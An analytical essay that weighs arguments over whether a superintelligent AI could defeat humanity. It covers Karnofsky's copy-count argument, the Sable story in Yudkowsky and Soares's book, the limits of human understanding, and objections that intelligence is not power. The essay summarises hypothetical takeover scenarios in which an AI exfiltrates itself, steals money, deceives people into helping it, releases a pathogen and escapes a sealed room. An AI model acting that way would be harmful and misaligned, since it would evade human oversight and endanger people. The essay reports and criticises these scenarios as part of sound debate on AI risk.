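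Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the danger doesn't depend on superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AIs no cleverer than people could win through numbers. He supposes that the first human-level AI can do anything that a person working remotely at a computer can do. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same figure that Moravec reached for a brain. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for one year each.

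Karnofsky writes that this many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, so there might soon be billions of them.

Karnofsky's number depends on the ratio between two guesses, how much computing it takes to train the model and how much it takes to run it. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running took ten times as much, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies. Karnofsky says the central estimates in Cotra's report would give even more copies than his, though at a later date. More recently, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he expects that by about 2027 the computers that train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, at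 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 20 million to 200 million people, although Amodei adds that they might have to wait for the physical world to respond. The two estimates are close enough that Karnofsky's doesn't look absurd.

His argument does not depend on mysterious strategies. He asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

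The argument's weak point is coordination. Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and supposes that the AIs all cooperate against us "for some weird reason". Some people hope that rival companies and governments with their own AIs would keep the peace. He replies that only the total strength of AIs against humans matters if the AIs are willing to side with one another. Others expect warning signs, and he replies that rebels usually avoid hopeless, isolated attacks until they see a chance to win together. Both replies are sensible if the AIs share a goal, but if half of them sided with their owners, the two halves would mostly offset each other.

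### The 2025 book and its reviewers

The sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is titled "We'd Lose", with extra material online in *Resources for Chapter 6*. They compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". According to Kraus's 2025 Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they expect a superintelligence to find strategies in areas of science that nobody yet understands. They also expect it to think thousands of times faster than people, remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some of our irrational habits.

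Yudkowsky and Soares put the same case as a parable, which Alexander quotes in his review on Astral Codex Ten. Two million years ago, gods are playing a game with the Earth's species, and the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The others can't see how, since his apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god objects that a species can't just think its way into orbit, and asks where in the apes' bodies the rocket fuel would come from. The parable illustrates strong uncontainability well, because the gods can see the winning strategy without recognising it. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose the winner in hindsight, and the hominids took two million years to win.

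The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. It smuggles out a copy of itself, steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who think it is their boyfriend, and releases a virus that feels like a light cold but causes cancer a month later. It can't kill everybody yet, because it needs people to keep its computers running. So it offers to help with cures, and a desperate world gives it more computing power until it becomes a full superintelligence and no longer needs us.

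Readers can follow all of this, so the story can't contain a strategy that they wouldn't recognise, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, they say that the particular technologies in their last chapter on Sable are speculative, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics. As with the bet on Deep Blue, they are predicting the outcome without knowing the moves, but nobody has ever seen a player reach this outcome.

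Reviewers mostly found this step less convincing than the authors do. Kraus replies that "intelligence is not the same as power", and argues that people could have stopped Sable at several points in the story. He says laboratories could have guarded the model and the germs better, and cheap AI systems could have searched Sable's memories and emails for signs of malice. He also doubts that even a superintelligence would quickly invent microscopic self-replicating factories, and notes that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might resist a takeover.

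Alexander accepts that the danger is real but dislikes the story for a different reason. Sable becomes dangerous because of a new technique that lets it get much smarter by running on more chips at once. He thinks the story needs that technique to make one AI go from safe to dangerous overnight. He also thinks the story's clever ways for an AI to escape onto the internet answer an objection from about 2005, which is outdated because companies now readily connect AIs to everything. In the scenario he prefers, people hand over control of the economy bit by bit because it is profitable. That requires even less ingenuity from the AI than Karnofsky's argument does.

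Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the use of a "daisy chain of thought experiments" to support an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. A commenter on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post about the book, says the book places a future AI in a world with today's defences. He compares this to predicting an asteroid strike a hundred years from now while assuming that nobody will get any better at deflecting asteroids.

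### Can anybody show that the claim is wrong?

Suppose a sceptic proposes to keep a superintelligence in a sealed room. A believer says it will talk the guard into letting it out. If the sceptic removes the guard, the believer says it will turn its circuits into a radio. If the sceptic shields the room, the believer says it will use physics we haven't discovered. Because the believer always has another answer, many people suspect that he isn't really claiming anything.

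Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, though mainly over what AIs would want. They argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences but not about the systems that come before them. Similarly, without specific evidence, suspecting that a colleague has poisoned the home-made cookies they brought to the office isn't a reason to refuse one. The three aren't neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that they say critics accuse of work that will destroy the world.

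The objection is partly right. The claim that some winning strategy exists is false only if every strategy fails. We can check every strategy in tic-tac-toe, but by definition we can't in a rich domain, so ruling out strategies one by one will never refute the claim there. The claim becomes completely empty if its defenders also refuse to count any machine that loses as a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it is about cognitive performance and doesn't mention winning.

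People still take some claims of this form seriously. A week of failed attacks can't refute a security expert who says that a large computer system probably has a hole somewhere. We believe her because experts have looked at many such systems and usually found holes. Alexander complains in his review that some critics demand an exact model of when and why AI will cause a disaster, yet worry about other things, such as AI eroding social trust, without one. A reader of the Barnett and colleagues essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected to the demand that only empirical evidence count. That seems right, but a claim without experimental evidence needs another kind of support, and people's inability to imagine how something would happen doesn't support the claim that it would.

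The believer's three replies about the sealed room deserve different amounts of credence because the evidence for them differs. People have talked their way past guards throughout history. Bird and Layzell's circuit is a precedent for the improvised radio, although no intelligent agent designed it. There is no precedent for a mind discovering new physics from inside a sealed room.

### Which domains have a track record

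Chess and Go provide excellent evidence that machines can beat people with moves they can't foresee. Before 1997, the claim that a machine would beat the world chess champion this way was a risky prediction, and it came true. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times, and it won the game. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely. So even where the argument has its best evidence, the weaker side sometimes found a move that the stronger side hadn't foreseen. AlphaZero, a stronger program than AlphaGo, lost 24 of 1,200 chess games against Stockfish.

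Hacking ability is easy to test because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and AI systems already find real security holes. Karnofsky's impression is that such holes are so common that reasonably competent people can find many of them. Experimenters can also compare how persuasive machines and people are by counting changed minds and donations, but changing someone's opinion about a policy doesn't show that a machine could persuade a guard or a general to betray his own side.

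Strategizing is the superpower that a takeover would most depend on, and its record is poor. Wars and political struggles are rare, each one is different, and the results take years to come in, so neither people nor machines get nearly as much practice as a chess program does. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* looks at how human experts think and finds real limits to prediction, but concludes that these limits don't put much of an upper bound on what AI could do, and that AIs might become dominant within days or weeks. However, the lack of a known upper bound isn't evidence that a machine would get that far.

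Believers can fairly reply that success in many separate domains is some evidence about the next one, especially if a single system has achieved it. A chess program's rating is no evidence of its ability to run a war, because the program can only play chess. But if a general system were the best in the world at hacking, persuasion, engineering and business, it would be rash to assume that its skill did not extend to war and politics.

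Whether anyone will see such a record in time depends on how suddenly AIs become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp line between an AI that is too weak to kill us and one that would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stretch in between, when AIs would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. During that stretch, AIs with bad aims would try smaller things first, and people would learn from how often those attempts succeeded. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first clear evidence about war and politics would come too late to use.

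## The case that people are not to AI as bees are to people

The eleventh-century woman who wouldn't recognise an air conditioner could have learned how one works. The bee comparison implies something worse, that we wouldn't understand a superintelligence however long it taught us. Some computer scientists and physicists reject this because they think there is a single threshold, which people have crossed and bees haven't. On this view, a machine could be far faster than us and remember far more, but it couldn't have thoughts that we could never understand.

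### One machine that can run any procedure

The idea of a threshold comes from the 1936 paper in which Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. He imagined a simple machine with a finite table of rules and an endless paper tape. At each step it reads one square of the tape and, depending on the symbol there and its internal state, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and goes into a new state.

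Because the table is finite, it can be written as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing described a single machine that reads any such table, finds the rule that applies, carries it out, notes the new state and starts again. This universal machine can do whatever any other machine of the kind can do. Turing modelled his machines on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, so a patient clerk with enough paper can also run any program by hand, including a superintelligence if it is a program.

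*The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 post on Aaronson's blog, uses this result against the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. A machine without a tape, which computer scientists call a finite automaton, is much weaker than Turing's. If it has ten internal states, it can't reliably check whether the brackets in a formula balance. There are eleven possible numbers of opening brackets from zero to ten, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, and it will get one of them wrong. Computer scientists have found no further jump in power as large as the one a tape adds. Aaronson writes that "there is a ceiling to computational expressive power", and that above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though perhaps slowly. If AIs merely think faster, we could still understand history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

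The post's forecast hasn't aged well. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, and in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* he admits that even in 2019 he didn't expect anything like today's chatbots to arrive as soon as they did. But his argument about the ceiling depends on the Church–Turing thesis, not on when AI arrives. The thesis is that Turing's machines can carry out every step-by-step method. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea, but nobody has found an exception in ninety years.

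Bees can learn a surprising amount, but nobody has taught one to follow an arbitrary list of written instructions. A person's memory is finite too, so without paper a person is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. Unlike a bee, though, a person can use paper to store symbols and read them back, as a Turing machine uses its tape.

### Universal explainers

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people are universal explainers. According to *Universal explainers*, the DYEL podcast's entry on the term, this means that any human mind could in principle understand any explanation that any other human mind can, given enough time and the right knowledge. On this view, people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but not in that capacity. Deutsch extends the claim to machines,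 so an artificial mind that could explain things would be a person of the same type as us. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

In the book, Deutsch considers a version of the bee comparison from the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can use computers to make up the shortage, as we have long used pencil and paper. If we lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers that no better than a belief in the supernatural. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that there are "no insuperable impediments to the creation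 of knowledge other than laws of physics".

The second half of the dilemma is weak. Something can have a natural explanation that a particular kind of creature can't understand, just as monkeys can't understand the explanation of electrons. Deutsch can answer that monkeys, unlike us, don't explain anything, but he would then be assuming that the ability to explain is all or nothing, which is what he needed to establish.

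Turing's result doesn't establish that human understanding is universal, because running a procedure is different from understanding it. In 1952 Turing played a game of chess by working through his own chess program on paper, at about half an hour a move. Given enough time, someone who did the same with a modern program would play better than any grandmaster, and might know no more about chess afterwards. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar example. As a kindergartner, its author could have learned the symbol-shuffling needed for Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. One commenter on the post adds that we can't confirm our own universality by looking for exceptions, since if there is something that humans can't think of, no human will think of it.

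Deutsch's way of handling apparent exceptions makes his claim still harder to test. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked whether adults who can't manage simple tasks, such as finding information on a driver's licence, could really explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that a few people have damaged brains, but that if 24% of the population fails, the fault is definitely in the software (what they have learned) and not the hardware. Similarly, he writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of our species' history, though not because their brains were inadequate. He may well be right, since there is little sign that brains improved much over the period when culture took off. But if he puts every failure to understand down to missing knowledge, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

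### Minds with built-in limits

Several philosophers think that human beings, like other animals, have a fixed range of possible thoughts. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. He believes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness and that we'll never grasp it. Introspection shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain from outside won't show us this either.

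The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the example of monkeys and electrons in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's book. He wrote that the monkey can't understand the question, let alone the answer, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn had imagined one, a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could wonder why solid things are solid, but it could never form the idea of an atom. McGinn also mentioned five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. But the first example is imaginary, and the children may understand relativity when they grow up.

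Dennett's request is hard to meet, though, because we know of only one species that asks such questions. His point about the monkey also gives little comfort about superintelligence. If a machine worked on subjects we couldn't ask about, we, like the monkey, wouldn't be baffled, and we might not notice that we were missing anything.

Jerry Fodor argued more generally that all minds, including human ones, are bounded. A mind needs some built-in structure to have beliefs at all, which is why a brick has none, and Fodor could not see how any structure could fail to limit the beliefs a mind can hold. This would apply to a superintelligence too, so people and a superintelligence might each be able to grasp some things that the other could not.

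Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that our minds are constrained and that some parts of the world may be closed to us, but denies that the second follows from the first. Fodor's argument concerns ways of representing the world, and there may be several ways to represent the same fact. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists usually describe a quantum state as a vector in an abstract space, but they can also use a Wigner function, which resembles a map of probabilities except that some of them can be negative. The two descriptions look quite different but give the same predictions. An alien might use a third description that no human could follow, but the alien wouldn't necessarily know anything about electrons that we don't.

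Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a biological truism that human abilities have limits. The genes that let us grow arms also stop us growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Chomsky divides questions into problems, which we could solve, and mysteries, which we couldn't, and adds that a mystery for one species may be easy for another. One of his examples is bees, which navigate by instinct in ways we can't, though he concedes that we can sometimes match them with sophisticated instruments.

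Chomsky also replies to Deutsch directly. He accepts that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but says that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, and none of them is Greek. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but they don't include the square root of two or most other real numbers. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers that we can understand everything from the fact that we'll never run out of things to understand. It is a weaker answer to Turing, whose machine can run not just infinitely many procedures but every procedure that any other machine can. Greek is also a poor example of a barrier, because English speakers can learn it. But Chomsky's point does apply to Deutsch's added step from procedures to explanations.

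### What pencils and colleagues add

When Chomsky mentions instruments, he comes close to his critics' main objection. Dennett remarks that we probably couldn't grasp long division without pencil and paper. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, develop this into a general reply. They accept that an unaided brain has limits, but think they are often trivial, because people extend their brains with writing, mathematics, computers and above all one another. Scientists can model the climate, though none of them could do it in their head. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson. One later paper that measured the particle's mass had more than 5,000 authors.

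Boudry and his co-authors also distinguish representing a thing from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out every property of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but probably none of them can picture one. Engineers account for the curvature of space-time to make satellite navigation accurate, but they can't imagine it as they imagine a falling apple. Similarly, Chomsky says that Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and that scientists eventually gave up on a world they could picture and settled for theories they could understand.

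They liken animals to adding machines and people to universal computers, and doubt that people will ever hit a wall. They think we are more likely to reach a swamp, where each advance takes more effort than the last but no step is impossible. To show how easily an outsider could underestimate us, they imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that humans evolved among slow, middle-sized objects and so will never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. Humans now understand both, although our biology has hardly changed since then.

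The history is impressive, but it is a biased sample. It includes only theories that people managed to find, so it couldn't include any that are beyond us. Boudry and colleagues say that believers in permanent mysteries must show that no possible combination of tools would help, but nobody could show that or its opposite. They also allow that one day only a few people, "and eventually no-one at all", might be able to understand some theories, which is a serious concession for someone trying to understand a superintelligence.

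Their reply also raises a question about what counts as a tool. If computers can do the hard work, a person who gets good answers from a superintelligence has extended his mind in much the same way as the climate scientist. But it would be odd to say that the person understood the answers. The climate scientist at least knows which equations the computer solves, and somebody could check them.

### A century for every hour

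Suppose the defenders of universality are right that people could follow any thought, given enough time. If a person needs a million times as long as the machine, a thought that takes the machine an hour would take the person a million hours, which is 114 years without sleep or 500 years of ordinary working hours. During those 114 years the machine would do another million hours of thinking, and each of those hours would take the person another 114 years to follow.

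A factor of a million is not absurd, given how much faster electronics is than neurons, but nobody knows whether a mind would speed up as much as its parts. The problem is much smaller at lower speeds. If the machine were a hundred times as fast as a person, the top of the range Amodei expects, a person could follow an hour of its thinking in two and a half working weeks. At the ten thousand times that Aaronson mentions, it would take five working years.

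We could share the work only where it splits into independent parts. A thousand people can check a thousand separate calculations at once, but they can't read a thousand-step argument a thousand times faster if each step makes sense only after the one before it.

Following a discovery is usually much easier than making it, which is the best practical reason to expect that we could learn from a much faster mind. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the two numbers had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in less than an hour. A much faster mind might also spend most of its time on dead ends that we would never need to revisit.

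But some results may have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof, produced by a computer with no intelligence, fills 200 terabytes and would take a person about 250,000 years to read at an ordinary speed. A teenager can understand the result, and a programmer can understand how another program checks the proof, but nobody has found a reason a person could take in for why the colouring fails at 7,825.

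Memory is a similar problem, because Turing's machine has an endless tape and no person does. Psychologists estimate that we can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. Paper lets us store more, but we can still take in only a few pieces at a time, and we can't see a pattern in things we never consider together. Someone who read out a trillion numbers from an AI model, at one a second, would need about 32,000 years. His descendants could continue the job, as later scientists continue the work of earlier ones, but then perhaps nobody would ever understand the whole.

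If universality is true, it refutes the bee comparison as Urban states it, because no amount of time would teach a bee Keynesian economics. But we might still not understand a machine's plan in time to decide whether to allow it. If following the plan would take us a century, we would be no better able to make that decision than if we could never understand it.

### Predicting a greater mind

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't predict what a superintelligence will do. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, he could make the same decisions himself, so he would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

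This proof formalizes Vinge's point about chess programs and stories, but it establishes less than it appears to. A person can predict some of a superintelligence's decisions, such as its answer when asked to add two and two. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict all its actions "precisely and consistently". The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. Turing's clerk could in principle work out what a superintelligent program would do by running it on paper, if he had a copy of the program and everything it was reacting to. He wouldn't be as smart as the program in any useful sense, and he would finish his prediction long after the event. He may have no faster method, since Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's view that some programs are so complex that we can learn what they do only by running them.

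Yampolskiy doesn't think we are helpless. He cites several writers who expect to be able to predict something about a world with superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that we might predict much more if we knew its values. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls it ridiculous to say that we could make no useful predictions, since the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities.

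The proof has even less to do with understanding. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but not the same. If we replace "predict" with "understand afterwards", the proof fails at the second step, because a person can understand a decision once somebody has explained it without having been able to make it. Cole's audience could all follow his multiplication, though they couldn't have predicted the two numbers, and physics students learn relativity without being as clever as Einstein.

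Understanding a machine's action afterwards helps much less if nobody can undo it. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability rules out completely safe AI, but that we can make AI safer because some predictions about it are still possible.

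## The case that intelligence alone is not power

Whether or not people could understand a superintelligence's plan, someone or something would have to carry it out. Urban assumes that a mind that knows how to do something can do it, and he never defends this. His critics complain that believers argue at length about what a superintelligence could think, then describe what it could do without arguing for it.

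To change the world, an agent needs facts about how things stand, materials, energy, hands or machines, time, and the help of other agents, or at least their failure to stop it. More intelligence helps an agent use these things well but doesn't supply them. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend two of those years thinking and eight waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. If they could think infinitely fast, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when only part of it can use them. Thinking would have to take up 99% of a project's time for infinitely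 fast thinking to make the project a hundred times as fast.

Defenders can reply that a better mind would also shorten the other eight years, by choosing better experiments or running a hundred at once. Intelligence can replace some labour and materials, and the two sides mostly disagree about how much.

### Cats and emus

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a humorous version of the objection in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, published as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site Idle Words. He concedes that brains are ordinary matter and that computers can still get much faster. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows which.

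Then he asks how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was still alive and almost completely paralysed, could not have persuaded the cat even if he had spent his career studying cats. Cegłowski expects people to call the example unfair to a disabled man. He answers that an AI would also begin without a body, on a server, and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Einstein, his next example, could use force, but that wouldn't depend on his intelligence, and the cat might still resist successfully.

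People get cats into carriers every day, with a thick towel, some tuna or a sedative from the vet. An owner who gives up usually has the strength and means to succeed, but he is fond of the cat and the appointment can wait. Somebody who wished the cat harm would find the job much easier. Hawking could also have asked one of his nurses to do it. Talking works far better on people than on cats, so an AI that could pay, persuade or trick a person could get help in the same way.

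Cegłowski's third example is the Emu War, in which, as he tells it, motorised Australian troops with machine guns lost to birds that scattered and disappeared into the landscape. The real expedition was smaller. In 1932 a major and two soldiers took two Lewis guns and ten thousand rounds to Western Australia, where some 20,000 emus were eating the farmers' wheat. They claimed 986 kills, at ten rounds a bird, and gave up. But in 1934 the government offered a bounty, and hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 birds in six months. The episode shows a clever plan failing because its targets moved, but it shows equally well the cleverer side trying again with a better plan.

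Cegłowski also draws the opposite conclusion from the bee comparison. If the gap between minds is large enough, he says, the greater mind might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That may be true, but predicting a creature doesn't require thinking like it. Beekeepers can calm a hive with smoke without knowing how it feels to be a bee.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that people are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although our ancestors never needed any of them and our brains have no separate part for each. Such general abilities seem useful for planning and invention, which seem useful for winning conflicts. The reply adds that machine minds would be easier to redesign and enlarge than brains. This is a good reason to expect intelligence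 to help in many kinds of conflict, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage in other resources intelligence could overcome.

### Thinkism

The fifth "heresy" in Kelly (2017), *The AI Cargo Cult*, is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the fallacy that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Researchers also need experiments, whose results often contradict one another and call for more experiments, and more thinking does not speed up a living cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

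Kelly expects simulations to help only up to a point. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one only because it leaves something out, and finding out whether the omission matters requires checking against a real cell, at the real cell's pace. He still has no doubt that a super AI would accelerate science. His argument therefore counts mainly against the claim that near-omnipotence would come soon.

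Kelly also denies that intelligence can grow without limit. He notes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, as far as science knows, and asks what evidence we have that we aren't already at the maximum. Bostrom's definition requires only a mind that greatly exceeds ours, so Kelly's point about infinity doesn't count against it. A reader replying to a similar argument by Hoel on The Intrinsic Perspective compares intelligence with speed, which can't exceed the speed of light. Machines that obey that limit can still be extremely fast by human standards.

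*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on gwern.net that answers both Kelly and Hoel, makes the same concession and says that an AI could threaten us without being able to solve every problem. It also concedes that getting and using raw materials could be the main limit on a young AI, but then assumes that the AI has obtained what it needs "via some unspecified general villainy". The assumption is a reasonable way to keep an essay about minds on its subject, but Kelly and Cegłowski want somebody to defend it.

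### Newton and the iPhone

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, objects to arguments from magic. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complains of hysteria about how powerful AI will become and how quickly. The magazine version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* in MIT Technology Review, includes a thought experiment in which someone shows Isaac Newton an iPhone.

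Newton knew that a prism works forever, so he might guess that the phone would too. He lived a century before Michael Faraday and had no scientific understanding of electricity, so he wouldn't know that the phone needs charging. Since it gives light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with any imagined technology far enough from our own, because we don't know its limits. Once it looks like magic, he says, claims about it are "no longer falsifiable".

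This is a fair criticism of Urban's list of feats, since nobody can check an item on it by asking how the machine would do it. But Newton would have underestimated the phone as well as overestimated it. He would hardly have guessed that it could find its own position by satellite or carry a conversation to Australia. Not knowing a technology's limits is no reason to think that it has none or that they are close.

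### No free lunch

In 2017, Hoel first published the objection that no single mind could have all the abilities a superintelligence is supposed to have. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which prove that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems must do worse on another.

A simple result related to these theorems concerns a row of twenty cards, each red or black. Somebody sees the first nineteen and has to guess the last. Any nineteen cards could be followed by red or black, so any guess is right for one of the two possible rows and wrong for the other. Over all 1,048,576 possible rows, the cleverest rule therefore does no better than always guessing red.

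The proof works only if every row counts equally. In our world some patterns are far more common than others, and someone who guesses that the sun will rise tomorrow does very well. Hoel knows this, so he relies on a looser principle from evolution. Nobody could construct an organism that resists heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas, because an adaptation to one environment usually brings disadvantages in others. He thinks minds face similar trade-offs. In his view, no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go and also tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and plan world domination.

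One of Hoel's readers replied that humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite these trade-offs. There may be a limit beyond which every gain in one ability means a loss in another, but *There are no free lunches* gives reasons to think humans are a long way from it. Evolution selected our brains for reproducing and getting along in a group, with limited energy, so a machine could give up a lot that we need and it doesn't. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if getting better at one made us worse at the others.

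Hoel later added a note to his essay accepting that a single AI system can now do well at many tasks. He expects to see AI as general as a human in his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. Even if he is right, an agent that wants power needs only the abilities that bring power. It could use specialists for everything else, as a military commander who can't fly relies on pilots.

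### Knowledge spread over an economy

Cegłowski says that Intel's best engineers, marooned on an island with nothing but their knowledge, would need centuries to produce another microchip. The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general argument along these lines, notably in a long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. He thinks a mind's ability consists mostly of content, meaning a vast number of particular facts, skills and tools, each of which helps with only a few tasks. An economy grows in a similar way, through many small innovations that firms sell to one another or copy. A machine with a somewhat better design would still lack most of this content and would have to trade for it like everyone else. So Hanson doubts that one project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself in private.

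Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar argument. It compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. His power comes from discoveries that people shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from banks, phones and laws that let strangers cooperate. Grace adds that elephants don't rule over gnats despite being more intelligent, and that within one society, intelligence brings surprisingly little advantage. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

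She also points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She says anyone who expects a machine slightly smarter than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Copies could close that gap. Karnofsky calculated that there could be 300 million copies of the first human-level AI, enough to staff three thousand Manhattan Projects, and Amodei also expects copies to think faster than people. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Copies on a server could replace the physicists at Los Alamos, but they would need hired workers or robots to build and run the plants.

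Hanson's point about content is also weaker for machines, because much of that content is written down and they can read it. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games and, after three days of playing itself, surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that Go is an unusually tidy problem. Grace guesses that AIs would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, though she notes that some knowledge isn't on the internet. For example, a factory owner benefits from the ideas of the engineers who designed the plant without being able to state them.

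Her remaining doubt is about what people would let a machine do. Much of a modern person's power depends on wages, legal rights, a job and other people's trust. If AI systems can't own property and their earnings go to the companies that run them, even very clever ones may accumulate little. But people make these rules, and may change them once the machines are useful enough.

### A hundred modern people against Rome

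In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), XiXiDu, a member of the forum LessWrong, asks whether 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists could wipe out the Roman empire if they were sent back in time with machine guns. Their knowledge stands for everything an AI could work out by thinking, and the guns stand for its supercomputer. XiXiDu thinks the visitors would lose. The Romans would adapt, and the visitors would run out of ammunition and couldn't make more, because their knowledge is useful only with a whole technological civilisation behind it.

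The first commenter answered, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", meaning the men who landed in Mexico with Hernán Cortés. Others replied that Rome was larger and better armed than the Aztecs. One suggested that a mind running on a computer could have thousands of years of subjective time to devise a plan. Another answered that thinking faster would not shorten the century of physical work needed to build a modern industry, and that the Romans would have that century to stop it.

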